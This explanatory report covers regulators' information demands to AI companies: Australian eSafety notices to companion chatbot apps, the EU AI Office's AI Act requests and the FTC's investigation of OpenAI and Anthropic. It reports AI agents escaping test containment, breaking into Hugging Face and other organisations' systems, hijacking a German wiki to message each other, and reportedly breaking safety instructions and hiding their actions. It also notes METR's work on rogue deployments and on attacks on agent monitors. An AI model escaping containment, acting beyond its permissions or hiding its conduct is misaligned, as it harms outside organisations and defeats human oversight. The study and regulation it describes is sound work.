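Chub AI checked none of its models' output for sexual or self-harm material. It said it chose models it believed were less likely to produce adult content, but it could not verify this in use. Nomi checked messages for self-harm on only half of its models, and its own model was not among them. It argued that a well-trained model learns to recognise distress and respond with empathy.

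Character.AI confirmed 642 user reports about self-harm in those three months, whereas Chai confirmed 28, Nomi confirmed two and Chub AI gave no figure. These figures don't show that Character.AI was the most dangerous, because it was much larger than the other three and eSafety had asked only about reports of content that broke a company's own rules. Chub AI's rules did not mention self-harm, so it had no such violations to count.

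eSafety did not test any of the answers, and the published summary contains at least one apparent contradiction. eSafety listed Chai among the services that did not direct users to help, but Chai said that its separate model offered "resources and de-escalation for self-harm". A researcher could have settled the question by sending Chai a few test messages.

### Why Chub AI left and still had to answer

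Chub AI was the only one of the four to leave Australia. It blocked the country 15 days before eSafety issued the notices, so the formal demand did not cause its departure. Earlier contact may have contributed, because eSafety wrote that the company decided to leave while the regulator was engaging with providers about child safety. Chub AI had already blocked its explicit characters in Australia in July 2025. When Australians searched for some characters, it told them that the law restricted the content and added, "Please use a VPN." A VPN would let them get around the block by making them appear to be in another country.

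eSafety sent Chub AI a notice anyway, because its service had been available in Australia during the months in question, and the company answered. Its departure protected Australian children from then on, at least those without a VPN, but did not spare it from describing its earlier conduct. Clearview had a similar experience in Canada, where regulators finished their investigation after it left.

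### Publication as pressure

eSafety can publish summaries of what companies tell it, and it describes publication as "a powerful regulatory lever". It wrote about the companies by name, although it withheld some sensitive details. A parent can therefore find out that Chub AI had no safety staff. If the FTC reports on companion chatbots as it did on cloud partnerships, parents may learn only that "at least one" company had none.

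eSafety also consulted the companies again before it published. This gave them a chance to report improvements alongside their embarrassing answers, and some did. It is hard to say how much of this was due to the prospect of publicity. New Australian rules on protecting children from sexual and self-harm material took effect for most services on 9 March 2026, the day after the date Chai gave for ending free chats. Breaking them can cost a company up to A$49.5 million per breach. Those rules probably explain Chai's decision better than the notice does, and they may also have influenced Character.AI and Nomi.

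The Australian study also missed most of the children it was meant to help. In an eSafety survey of 1,950 children aged 10 to 17, 79% had used an AI assistant or companion, but only 8% had used a companion app. More than half of the children who had used either kind had done so for companion-like purposes, such as getting advice or talking about their feelings. The FTC sent its orders to the makers of ChatGPT, Gemini and Meta AI as well as to Character.AI, so the answers it holds are probably much more important than eSafety's.

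### When the company that received the demand disappears

X tried to use a merger to escape an earlier eSafety notice. In February 2023 the regulator asked Twitter, Inc. how it was dealing with child sexual abuse material. Three weeks later, Twitter merged into X Corp and ceased to exist as a separate company. X Corp did not answer some of the questions, and in October eSafety fined it A$610,500.

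In *X Corp v eSafety Commissioner*, X Corp argued that the notice had bound only Twitter and had lapsed when Twitter merged into X Corp. The Federal Court of Australia rejected this argument in October 2024. X Corp had taken over Twitter's liabilities under Nevada law, which governed the merger, and the court held that these included the duty to answer the notice. X Corp lost its appeal in July 2025. If it had won, a company could have avoided answering a regulator's questions by reorganising before the deadline.

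Character.AI filed for bankruptcy on 12 October 2026, 13 months after the FTC's order. In *An Update on Character.ai* (2026), the company blamed "legal, regulatory, and operational headwinds" and said it would close the platform if it found no suitable buyer. In court papers, it mentioned high costs, possible liabilities from lawsuits and "regulatory engagement", according to Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Files for Chapter 11 in Delaware* (2026). These statements don't show how much the FTC's or eSafety's questions contributed to the bankruptcy, and answering those questions probably cost far less than the lawsuits.

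Two days later, a group of state attorneys general told the bankruptcy court that any sale of the company, its product or its users' data must address unresolved safety and privacy problems. Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026) describes their filing as a way of reserving the right to object later. They had good reason to act before a sale, because an American bankruptcy judge can let a buyer take a company's assets without many of its old liabilities. X Corp, by contrast, inherited Twitter's duties because the two companies merged. A regulator that still wants answers from Character.AI may therefore need to get them before a sale or have the court make them a condition of it.

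## The EU AI Office's first requests under the AI Act

On 24 August 2026 the European Commission's AI Office sent its first formal requests for information to more than 30 companies that develop general-purpose AI models. In October it put further questions to OpenAI and Anthropic about incidents in which their AI agents (models that carry out tasks on their own) had got out of test environments and into other organisations' systems. Both companies replied. On 4 December the Commission was still assessing the replies, and Bloomberg reported that it was preparing formal investigations of both companies.

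OpenAI and Anthropic could have argued, as DeepSeek and Clearview did in Europe, that the law did not apply to them. Some lawyers think the two companies would have a good case, because the AI Act exempts the testing of models that are not yet on the market. Neither company appears to have refused to answer on that ground.

### The year before August 2026

The AI Act's duties for general-purpose models began on 2 August 2025. Every provider had to keep technical documentation, publish a summary of its training data and have a policy for respecting EU copyright law. Providers of the most capable models, which the Act classes as posing "systemic risk", also had to test them, reduce the risks, keep the models secure and report serious incidents. But for the first year the Commission could not investigate providers, order them to make changes or fine them, as Tech Policy Press pointed out shortly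 before those powers took effect.

The AI Office spent that year in informal "technical compliance dialogues" with developers. In *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, Mätzler calls the Office's approach in this period "very cooperative". He is a founder of Prighter, the Vienna firm that DeepSeek hired as its EU representative, so he saw the talks from the companies' side.

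Companies can also sign the Commission's voluntary Code of Practice to show how they meet their duties. *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Mistral AI and OpenAI among the signatories and Meta as the best-known company that did not sign. According to the Commission's guidelines, signatories can expect more trust, while other companies can expect more requests for information and will have to answer in more detail.

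This makes some sense, since a company that has not adopted the common standard has to explain its own. It also makes signing more attractive. But a regulator that asks fewer questions of companies it trusts may miss problems at them. OpenAI and Anthropic, two of the companies whose agents broke out in the summer of 2026, had signed.

Before August, the EU could examine an unreleased or restricted model only if the developer agreed. OpenAI offered access to GPT-5.5 Cyber, a model for cybersecurity work. Talks with Anthropic over Claude Mythos Preview, which the company had restricted because of its hacking ability, went more slowly. By June, Anthropic had offered ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, access to the model, according to Agence Europe. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, said that from August "requests for information and, where necessary,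 access to models will become mandatory".

### What the Commission can do now

Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has had several ways to follow up when talks with an AI developer produce no result. It uses most of them through the AI Office.

| Step | What the Commission can do | Announced use by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Structured dialogue | Discuss a model's testing and safeguards with the provider before a formal step | None under that name |
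| Request for information (Article 91) | Demand documents and written answers | August and October 2026 |
| Model evaluation (Article 92) | Test the model, or appoint independent experts to do so, with access that can extend to its source code | None |
| Required measures (Article 93) | Order the provider to comply, reduce a risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model | None |
| Fine (Article 101) | Fine the provider, usually up to 3% of worldwide turnover | None |

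The Commission can evaluate a model only if the information it received under Article 91 was insufficient or if it is investigating a systemic risk, for example after a warning from its scientific advisers. A company that answers a request for information badly therefore risks a fine and may also have to give outside testers access to the model.

Article 93 also allows something like a settlement. If a provider offers commitments that deal with a systemic risk, the Commission can make them binding and declare that it sees no need for further action. Christoph compares this to EU competition cases, in which companies often promise to change their conduct and the Commission closes the case without finding an infringement. X's undertaking to the Irish High Court in 2024 worked similarly, except that the regulator had to go through a court.

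It is less clear how quickly a company can be fined for not answering. According to Mätzler, the August letters were titled "Simple request for information". In EU competition law, the Commission can punish a company for a misleading answer to a simple request, but it has to follow up with a formal decision before it can punish a company for not answering. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* describes a similar sequence under the AI Act, in which the Commission can send a second request if a company does not answer, and the company risks a fine if it ignores that one. Article 101 itself does not require two attempts, so the Commission may have chosen to be more lenient in its first round. The article's ceiling of 3% of turnover also applies to ignoring a request, although Christoph gives 1%.

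The Commission's procedural regulation for these cases took effect on 10 August, two weeks before the first requests went out. Each request restarts the time limit for fines, so after the October requests the Commission had until October 2031 to impose fines for the summer's incidents, if they turn out to be infringements.

### The Scientific Panel

The AI Act's Scientific Panel advises the AI Office on how to evaluate models and can warn it about systemic risks. The panel has 60 independent experts, most of them academics, whom the European Commission appoints for two years at a time.

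If a simple majority of the Panel approves such a warning, the Commission can use it as grounds to request information, evaluate a model or require measures, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts*. The warning can also lead the Commission to classify a model as posing systemic risk, which brings the stricter duties. If a third of its members agree, the Panel can ask the Commission to obtain information from a provider on its behalf.

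This lets 20 experts outside the Commission press for questions that officials might prefer not to ask, though the Commission can still decline. The Commission does not appear to have announced any warning from the Panel. The Panel's most visible contribution has been to suggest questions for OpenAI and Anthropic.

### The August round

In *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*, Borak (2026) reports that, according to a Commission spokesman, the requests went to more than 30 companies in the US, Europe and Asia. Virkkunen's interview with Euractiv suggests that the AI Office asked two sets of questions and sent the safety questions to a smaller group.

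She said some developers of the most advanced models had received questions about safety:

- how they protect their models and the buildings and machines that house them, so that neither people nor an AI can steal a model
- how much access they give to outside evaluators, and what they do with outsiders' safety recommendations
- how they monitor the use of a model after release.

The AI Office sent its other questions, which concerned copyright, to the larger group. These developers had either not published the required summary of their training data or not answered the office's informal questions about copyright. Euractiv had earlier reported that many developers had published only sketchy summaries or none.

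Mätzler's account differs slightly. He writes that providers of models with systemic risk received additional questions about their duties under Article 55, which implies they also got the general ones. Both accounts can be right if the letters varied by company.

The copyright requests are the better evidence of what informal supervision achieved. The duty to publish a training summary had applied for a year and was fairly easy to understand, yet enough companies had ignored it or the AI Office's questions to justify more than 30 formal letters. Some may have had until 2027 to comply, because the Act gives extra time for models already on the market in August 2025. Still, a company that had left an informal question unanswered had lost nothing by waiting.

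The safety requests had a different purpose, apparently to fill gaps in the AI Office's knowledge. Virkkunen said they did not go to every provider because the Commission had been in very close dialogue with some of them in recent months. This approach saves work, but it leaves the Commission with formal answers from some companies, which can be fined if those answers are misleading, and only statements made in voluntary talks from others.

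Virkkunen did not name the recipients. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and Mistral did not immediately respond when Euractiv asked whether they had received requests. Nothing from the recipients' answers to the AI Office seems to have become public, so outsiders cannot tell how many replied on time or what the office learned.

### Agents that got out of their tests

Before the AI Office sent its first letters, two of the companies it supervises had disclosed that their models had accessed real organisations' systems without authorisation during testing. On 21 July, OpenAI said that models it was testing had escaped and compromised parts of the production systems of Hugging Face, a model-sharing platform (Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026)). Hugging Face had detected the intrusion itself and announced it the week before, without knowing which model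 was responsible. Anthropic then disclosed that a Claude model had gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations during testing.

More disclosures followed. Google said in September that a Gemini model had entered the systems of three real companies during a cybersecurity test (Soares, 2026, *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough*). OpenAI filed an incident report with the Commission about a dormant German wiki that its agents had taken over and used to message each other.

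The timing of the wiki report matters because providers of models with systemic risk must report serious incidents "without undue delay", and this one had happened in the spring. The Commission's spokesperson, Thomas Regnier, would not say when OpenAI had filed the report, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki*, but he said that such reports are "not just a tick-box" and must be precise about what the company plans to do.

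*Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together* (2026), by the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, assessed the Hugging Face breach for the United Nations. The panel, which is separate from the EU's, has 40 experts, who thought the immediate lesson was that OpenAI had overlooked basic cybersecurity. They were more concerned that current training methods can lead agents to adopt goals of their own, knowingly break safety instructions and hide what they do. A regulator that saw the breach only as a cybersecurity failure would ask mainly about network security, but to address the panel's greater concern it would also have to ask how a company trains its models and whether the company can still trust its own tests of them.

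### When the AI Office asked about the incidents

*EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (Euronews, 2026) reported on 14 October that the AI Office had sent requests to OpenAI and Anthropic over the incidents. Both companies had already handed over documents voluntarily, but the AI Office judged the documents insufficient. Other reports connect the incidents with the August requests, which can give the impression that there was only one round of requests.

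Two speeches by Virkkunen help to distinguish the rounds of requests. On 9 October she told the Scientific Panel that the first requests had gone to providers of the most advanced models around the world. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that she described three topics and included under security whether models run in environments they cannot break out of. In Dublin on 14 October she listed "security, external evaluation and monitoring how models are used". She named no company in either speech. She had given Euractiv the same three topics in August, so both speeches describe the August round.

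The requests about the incidents came after the August letters. The European Commission's 25 November notice, *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*, says that the Panel had contributed questions to the incident requests since its meeting on 9 October, so the August letters could not have contained those questions. Bloomberg's sources also date the incident requests to October. If Euronews was right that they had gone out by the morning of the 14th, the AI Office sent them within five days of the meeting. The two sets of requests are easy to confuse because the August letters had already touched on containment and Virkkunen's Dublin speech came on the same day as the Euronews report.

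According to the Commission's notice, the AI Office asked OpenAI and Anthropic about

1. all instances in which their models had breached containment,
2. whether any of these had affected the EU, and
3. what the companies had changed in their risk assessment and their safety and security practices as a result.

The word "all" is probably the most important part. In a voluntary disclosure, a company chooses which incidents to describe, usually those that outsiders have discovered or soon will. But it can be fined for leaving an incident out of a formal answer. The third question also gave both companies a reason to change their practices before they answered, because it would have been awkward to reply that they had changed nothing.

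On 4 December, a Commission spokesperson told Bloomberg that it had "only sent requests for information" and was assessing the replies from OpenAI and Anthropic (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*). People familiar with the matter said formal proceedings could open that month or slip to January. If they open by then, the Commission will have moved from requests to a formal case in about three months or less.

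### Whether the Act covers a test that goes wrong

Under Article 2(8), the AI Act does not apply to research, testing or development on a model before the developer places it on the market or puts it into service. OpenAI's and Anthropic's agents escaped during tests. Barry Scannell, a partner at the law firm William Fry, told Euronews that the Act "very clearly doesn't apply to the development and testing activity", as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026). He thought it "a bit of a stretch" to treat an escape as putting an agent into service.

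The Act's wording supports him on that point. It defines putting a system into service as supplying it for first use for its intended purpose, and nobody at OpenAI intended its agents to enter Hugging Face. In *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident*, Küsters also concludes that the breach probably falls outside the Act's incident-reporting rules, even though he considers it the most consequential AI security incident so far.

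The exemption can also be defended on practical grounds. Lawmakers wanted developers to discover dangerous behaviour before release, and the most useful tests often give a model a real opportunity to misbehave. If a company can be fined when such a test goes wrong, it may run easier tests or say less about the hard ones. Companies also need to know in advance which conduct can lead to a fine of 3% of their turnover.

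The Commission accepts part of this. An official told Euronews, "We won't enforce in the testing phase", but argued that the Act becomes enforceable once a model escapes and has an impact on the EU market. The breach affected some of Hugging Face's EU customers. The Commission compares this to a virus escaping from a laboratory, where permission to study the virus is no defence once people outside fall ill.

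The comparison describes the danger well, but it is a weak reading of Article 2(8), which depends on whether the model was on the market, not on where the damage occurred. The Commission can make three better arguments from the Act itself.

- Real-world testing: the exemption does not extend to testing in real-world conditions. An agent inside another company's production systems was certainly in the real world. But the Act defines such testing as a trial of a system for its intended purpose outside the laboratory, so an accidental escape fits the definition badly.
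- Risks from development: Article 55 requires providers of models with systemic risk to assess and reduce risks that may stem from a model's development, as well as from its sale and use. On this view, the Commission does not have to show that anyone put the escaped agent into service. It has to show that the company managed the risks of its own development work badly. Bloomberg's sources seem to have this argument in mind, since they said the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research.
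- Models already on sale: the European DIGITAL SME Alliance, a trade association, pointed out that one of the two OpenAI models involved, GPT-5.6 Sol, was a released product available in Europe. The exemption covers only work done before a model reaches the market.

The last argument looks strongest if GPT-5.6 Sol was already on sale when it broke out, because OpenAI would then be relying on an exemption whose wording excludes the model. It would apply to Anthropic only if the model in its incidents was also on sale. The argument about development risks covers more cases but is less certain. OpenAI could reply that Article 55 governs how providers manage models they sell, and that Article 2(8) would have very little effect if the same duties applied to every experiment.

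Unreleased models are the hardest case. *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* (Andrš, 2026) argues that they may still fall under the Act. The Act's preamble partly supports this, since it exempts a provider's purely internal use of its own model only if that use is not essential to a product or service for others and does not affect people's rights. A company that writes much of its commercial software with an unreleased model might therefore have to treat that model as if it were on the market. A model that exists only in a test fits this description less closely.

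OpenAI's conduct makes it harder for the company to deny that the Act applies. According to Euractiv, OpenAI notified the EU of the Hugging Face hack under the AI Act, and it later filed the report on the German wiki. It would have had little reason to file if it thought the law plainly irrelevant, though it may have done so as a precaution, and filing does not amount to accepting jurisdiction.

OpenAI could separately argue that a fine for its conduct in July would be retroactive. The Hugging Face breach happened that month, when OpenAI's duties already applied but the Commission could not yet impose fines. This defence would be weaker if poor security or risk assessment continued after 2 August, and it would not cover a misleading answer to the October questions.

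The Commission's power to request information seems much less open to legal challenge than its power to impose penalties. Both companies sell advanced models in the EU, so the Commission can ask how they manage the risks of those models whatever a court later decides about the escapes. Dropping the cases over an exemption would also embarrass EU officials, who have insisted in public that the Act is strong enough (AFP, *EU vows AI rules will protect Europeans. Will they?*, 2026). The dispute will matter most if the Commission imposes a fine and the company appeals to the Court of Justice.

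Even then, some of the Commission's remedies would fit poorly. It can order a company to withdraw a model from the market, but that does nothing about a model that was never on it. To prevent another escape, the Commission would have to order changes to how a company runs its tests, which is close to the activity that lawmakers exempted.

### Who can check the answers

In June 2026, 40 of the AI Office's 140 staff worked on AI safety, according to Agence Europe. Two months later the office wrote to more than 30 companies. Other staff probably dealt with much of the copyright material, but the 40 or so safety staff also have to read incident reports, run dialogues and prepare any formal case against OpenAI and Anthropic. The think tank Pour Demain, which Christoph cites, recommended having at least 160 people supervising general-purpose models by 2030.

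More staff would not solve the whole problem, because some answers are much harder to check than others. If a company writes that its model refuses to help with a cyberattack, the AI Office can test the model. But if the company reports that its models have breached containment four times, the Office has no obvious way to check whether there were more breaches. The evidence would be in the company's logs, and the company might have missed it too. According to Bot Mutiny, the Scientific Panel's experts told Virkkunen that many incidents may go unreported.

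The Hugging Face case was unusually favourable for a regulator because the victim detected the intrusion and could describe it independently. Even so, the European DIGITAL SME Alliance complained that almost everything the public knew about it came from the company responsible. A victim that noticed nothing could not help a regulator, and the Act does not let the AI Office make up for this by inspecting a developer's offices.

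The Office does have several partial substitutes. Mätzler writes that it has opened a whistleblower tool, a complaint tool and a channel through which companies that build on a model can report problems. An employee who knows that an answer left something out may be the most likely person to expose the omission. *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents* (Curi, 2026) reports that the FTC also sent OpenAI and Anthropic demands about safety incidents in the same week. A company that gave the two regulators different accounts would take a considerable risk, though neither regulator may ever see what the other received.

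The EU is also building its own capacity to test models. ENISA and the Commission's Joint Research Centre are testing Chinese open-weight models alongside American and European ones (Stanciuc, 2026, *ENISA and the JRC confirm tests of Chinese open-weight AI models*). Testers need the developer's cooperation or an order under Article 92 to run a closed model, but not an open-weight one. The European Commission announced in July that it would fund a separate EU evaluation capacity, which it expects to be operational in 2027, too late to help with the answers it received in the autumn of 2026.

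Model tests also have limits in a case about escapes, because an agent's behavior depends on its instructions, its tools and how well the developer has sealed off the test. An evaluator with access only to the finished model could learn what it is capable of, but not whether the company had ignored an alarm in July.

The AI Office seems aware of this. The European Commission's *Call for participants*, published on 27 November, invited proposals for "embedded evaluations", in which independent experts work inside a developer for an extended period with access similar to an employee's. They might see unreleased models, logs of how the company uses them internally, and its incident records. They could then compare the developer's answer to an RFI with the files it was based on.

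For now this is only the subject of an online workshop in January 2027. The AI Office is still asking who should count as qualified, how long the experts should stay, and when a developer may delay or redact their findings. An earlier workshop covered how independent outside evaluators need to be, and the AI Office published the results in the European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models*.

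The Commission probably could not force an unwilling company to accept embedded evaluators. Article 92 allows it to appoint experts and demand access to a model, but not to place evaluators in the company's office for months of conversations with staff. To settle a case, however, OpenAI or Anthropic could offer to admit them, and the Commission could then make that promise binding under Article 93.

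## The FTC's 2026 demands to OpenAI and Anthropic

On 14 October 2026 the FTC sent civil investigative demands to OpenAI and Anthropic about incidents in which their AI agents had escaped from tests and attacked other organisations. Twelve days later it demanded testimony from Anthropic executives. OpenAI promised to cooperate. Anthropic seems to have made no such promise in public, but it described the investigation to investors as it prepared to sell shares. By early December the FTC did not appear to have announced a complaint or a settlement.

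The agency also planned to question METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models and has seen unpublished evidence from inside the companies. Because the Trump administration had already quarrelled with Anthropic, some coverage focused on whether the FTC was singling the company out.

### How the investigation began

The *New York Post* revealed the investigation on 30 September, and the FTC confirmed it the same day. Officials gave different accounts of when it started. *FTC probe into OpenAI and Anthropic could force executives to testify* (Constantin, 2026) reports that one official told the *Post* that the FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, had begun it "a few weeks ago", but also that he did so before the attack on Hugging Face, which OpenAI disclosed in July. An FTC spokesperson told CBS News that it had opened in the summer. A Reuters report published by BNN Bloomberg, *FTC opens probe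 into AI giants including Anthropic and OpenAI* (2026), makes the weaker claim that Ferguson already had concerns about the companies and the attack made them more urgent. This version is the easiest to reconcile with the others.

The date matters because an investigation that began before the attack must have begun for some other reason. The FTC was already interested in AI companies by then. On 1 July it proposed a policy statement under which a company might be deceiving consumers if it secretly steered its AI towards "ideological objectives", according to MLex's *US FTC proposes policy statement addressing AI accuracy* (2026). A centre at the Open Markets Institute, which campaigns against corporate concentration, urged the agency to withdraw the proposal, arguing in *FTC Should Protect Consumers. Not Shield AI Companies from State Oversight* that the legal theory exceeded the FTC's authority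 and would undermine state AI laws. But nothing public connects this proposal to the investigation, and the documents the FTC later requested mostly concern other subjects.

The investigation was a change of direction for the FTC, which the White House had told in 2025 not to burden AI innovation. It became public the day after leaders of Google, OpenAI and Anthropic, among them Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, went to the White House to sign a voluntary agreement on safety. President Trump had repeatedly called fears about AI a hoax, but he had also said that the government could use existing laws, which include the FTC Act, against AI companies that caused harm.

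### What the FTC asked for

Each CID ran to more than 50 pages, compared with 20 for the one OpenAI received in 2023. Curi, citing a person familiar with the matter, reported that the FTC asked both companies for marketing materials and for documents on security incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. The text has not leaked this time, so outsiders do not know the exact questions. CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* reports that a spokesperson confirmed the agency was looking for possible violations of consumer protection law.

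The request for marketing materials suggests one reason the FTC might treat an attack on a platform for AI developers as a consumer matter. If a company advertised its models as safe while its own records described agents that ignored instructions, the FTC could accuse it of deception. The FTC could also call the testing unfair, but would then have to show actual or likely harm to consumers. Ferguson seemed to favour broad liability. A week before the investigation became public, he suggested that developers who instruct agents in cybersecurity tests should be responsible for the harm if those agents hack somebody.

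*FTC Confirms Probe of OpenAI, Anthropic Over Consumer Risks* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) cites ABC News as noting that FTC investigations can lead to civil penalties. But a first deception usually brings no fine, as in the OkCupid case, so OpenAI and Anthropic probably have more to fear from an order that restricts how they build or sell their models.

On 26 October the FTC sent demands for Anthropic executives to testify, a spokesperson confirmed in *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* (Curi, 2026). Individuals at other AI companies had also received such demands, but the spokesperson did not name them. This was fast for the FTC, which in its Match investigation did not question employees until 14 months after it had asked for documents. Early testimony lets FTC lawyers get executives' accounts on record before memories fade, but they may have to hold the interviews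 before they have read all the documents.

If Anthropic and OpenAI received the October CIDs on the day the FTC sent them, they had until 3 November at the latest to petition to quash them. There is no public sign that either company did.

### What the companies said

OpenAI told Axios that safety remained a top priority and added, "We will engage constructively with the FTC." Sam Altman had made much the same promise in 2023. The promise commits OpenAI to very little, since the company could engage constructively and still contest the scope of every question. According to Stanciuc (2026), in *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic over rogue AI safety incidents*, the first reports included no statement from Anthropic.

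Anthropic gave its fullest public response in its S-1, the registration statement a company files with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) before it sells shares to the public. It told investors that the FTC's investigation could lead to significant costs and to changes in the design of its models. It also warned that its position on AI safety could bring "heightened scrutiny, political backlash, or disproportionate regulatory action" (quoted in Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic IPO filing warns of 'political backlash' over AI safety*).

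A large legal bill would hardly affect a company of Anthropic's size, so the warning about model design is more important. An FTC settlement can ban a whole type of product, as Rytr's did until the agency cancelled the settlement. An order that limited how Anthropic tests its agents, or required it to delay a release, could harm the company much more than a fine.

Investors should not read too much into the phrase about disproportionate action. Anthropic listed more than 90 pages of risks, according to Law360's *Anthropic's 'Existential Risks' Warning Sets Stage For AI IPOs*, and companies write such pages partly to protect themselves from lawsuits. Mowshowitz's close reading of the document, *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026), calls most filings of this kind repetitious boilerplate. Deccan Chronicle's *Anthropic Warns Government Attitudes May Hurt Customer Ties, IPO Prospectus Shows* (2026)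 notes that companies, especially government contractors, routinely warn that policy changes could hurt them. Still, it is unusual for a company to tell investors that regulators may treat it worse than others because of its opinions.

### Why securities law brings inquiries into the open

The FTC's confidentiality rules bind the agency but not the company under investigation, so a private company can choose whether to discuss the investigation. A company that offers shares to the public has much less freedom to stay silent.

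SEC rules require a registration statement to describe the main factors that make the investment risky. The company must also disclose important legal proceedings, including any that it knows a government authority is contemplating. The test is whether the information is material, meaning there is a substantial likelihood that a reasonable investor would consider it important. If the company leaves out a material fact that it had to include, people who bought the shares can sue under section 11 of the Securities Act of 1933 without having to prove that the company meant to mislead them.

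The rules do not mention CIDs. Many investigations end without a case, and American courts have held that a company does not always have to disclose an investigation. But a company risks a lawsuit if it describes a danger as hypothetical after it has happened. In 2021 a federal appeals court let investors pursue claims against Google's parent, Alphabet, because it had not updated its warnings about privacy after discovering a bug that exposed users' data. Anthropic would have invited the same kind of lawsuit if it had written only that regulators might one day investigate it when it already had a 50-page demand from the FTC.

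A company can delay this disclosure for a while. Anthropic (2026) announced on 1 June that it had confidentially submitted a draft S-1. According to *Anthropic IPO Preview*, an investor research page, a company must publish the S-1 and all its earlier drafts at least 15 days before it starts presenting the offer to investors. Outsiders can then compare the drafts to see when a warning first appeared. A company must keep the document accurate until the SEC lets it take effect, so Anthropic had to consider whether the testimony demands of 26 October called for an amendment.

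The FTC had already confirmed the investigation, so investors did not need the S-1 to learn that it existed, but they did learn what Anthropic thought it might cost. If an investigation had not been leaked or confirmed, an S-1 could be the first public disclosure of it, and a regulator's confidential inquiry might become front-page news because its target wanted to raise money.

### METR as a witness

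METR, based in Berkeley, tests what AI models can do and whether they might escape human control. News reports disagreed about its role in the investigation. *FTC probes OpenAI, Anthropic, and METR* (Capelouto and Gold, 2026) described it as a subject of the investigation, like the companies. Reuters reported only that the FTC planned to demand information and testimony from it. In mid-October, Curi's source said that the agency would send demands to third-party AI organisations later. The FTC does not seem to have said since whether METR has received a demand.

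METR seems to be a potential witness rather than a target of the investigation. The FTC Act's ban on unfair and deceptive practices generally does not apply to genuine non-profits, but the FTC can send a civil investigative demand (CID) to anyone who may hold relevant material. The FTC could therefore question METR under oath even if it could not sue METR.

In February and March 2026, METR studied the risk of agents going rogue inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. The companies let it test internal models, read the reasoning those models wrote out before acting, and review unpublished evidence. METR concluded in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* that the agents plausibly had the ability and the motive to start a small "rogue deployment", in which agents run without anyone's knowledge or permission. According to METR's *June 2026 progress report* (2026), the agents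 could not have hidden a large one from a company that was actively looking for it. METR expected hidden large deployments to become harder to rule out in the following months.

In March, METR reported that one of its employees had spent three weeks attacking Anthropic's internal systems for monitoring agents and had found several new weaknesses. In August, METR published an independent investigation of the attack on Hugging Face.

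### The case for asking an outside evaluator

The FTC will want to know what the two companies understood about the danger before the incidents became public in July. METR wrote a private report for each company that took part in its spring study. The companies could decide which unpublished evidence METR disclosed, though METR says they had no editorial control over its public report. If a private report warned a company about a weakness that its agents later exploited, that would be strong evidence that the company had notice.

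The agency can ask the companies for those reports, but METR's copies would show whether the companies had handed over everything. METR may also have interview notes, drafts and correspondence about what a company did not want published. In the OkCupid case, the FTC accepted a written answer that it later called false, and it had nobody independent to ask. Sworn testimony from an evaluator could give the agency an independent account.

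There may be less to find than this suggests. METR stated that the companies had redacted nothing important to its conclusions, except where its public report says otherwise. It could also see only what the companies chose to show it. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) argues that METR is too close to the industry to be a real check on it. METR says that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works in a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. The FTC might get more candid answers from former employees.

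### How a demand could discourage cooperation

METR has no legal right to enter an AI company, and as Gyges points out, Anthropic can withdraw METR's access at any time. If companies come to expect that anything they show METR will reach the FTC, their lawyers will advise them to show it less, or to keep its findings out of writing.

Something similar has happened in cybersecurity. After a data breach, companies often hire outside investigators through a law firm, hoping to keep the findings legally privileged. In *How Privilege Undermines Cybersecurity* (2023), Schwarcz, Wolff and Woods found that lawyers often told these investigators not to put their recommendations in writing, or not to write a report at all. That left the companies with less to learn from. An AI developer could treat evaluators the same way, and then everyone, including the FTC, would know less about its models.

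The timing makes this worry more serious. In September, Amodei promised to give embedded outside evaluators such as METR access similar to an employee's, and said they would report incidents. Mowshowitz reads the S-1 as confirming that Anthropic will do this even if its rivals do not. OpenAI and others have to decide whether to do the same, and they will be watching what happens to METR.

The danger is probably smaller than it looks for material already in a company's own files, because the FTC can demand it from the company anyway. It is greater for the frank judgements that evaluators write for a company's private use. The FTC could limit the damage by asking the companies for METR's reports first and going to METR only to check for omissions. A legal duty to admit evaluators, which the FTC Act does not impose, would be a more lasting solution because companies could not then shut them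 out for answering a regulator.

The FTC's duty of confidentiality should ease a company's worries about trade secrets, but not about being sued, because the agency can use the company's material in a case against it.

METR does not appear to have published a response to the FTC's plans. On the day the plans became public, it posted written testimony that its president, Chris Painter, had given to the US Senate about the Hugging Face attack and the wider risks from agents. So it was already willing to help one part of the government voluntarily. It can also afford lawyers, as it raised about $71 million in commitments in the six months to August.

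### Whether the investigation is political

Anthropic had reason to be suspicious. It was in a dispute with the Pentagon over limits on military use of its models, and the Pentagon had called it a supply-chain risk. *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, explains that an appeals court let the Pentagon keep that designation, although a court in California had found a parallel one to be unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech. *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic included the Pentagon among the risks it named to investors.

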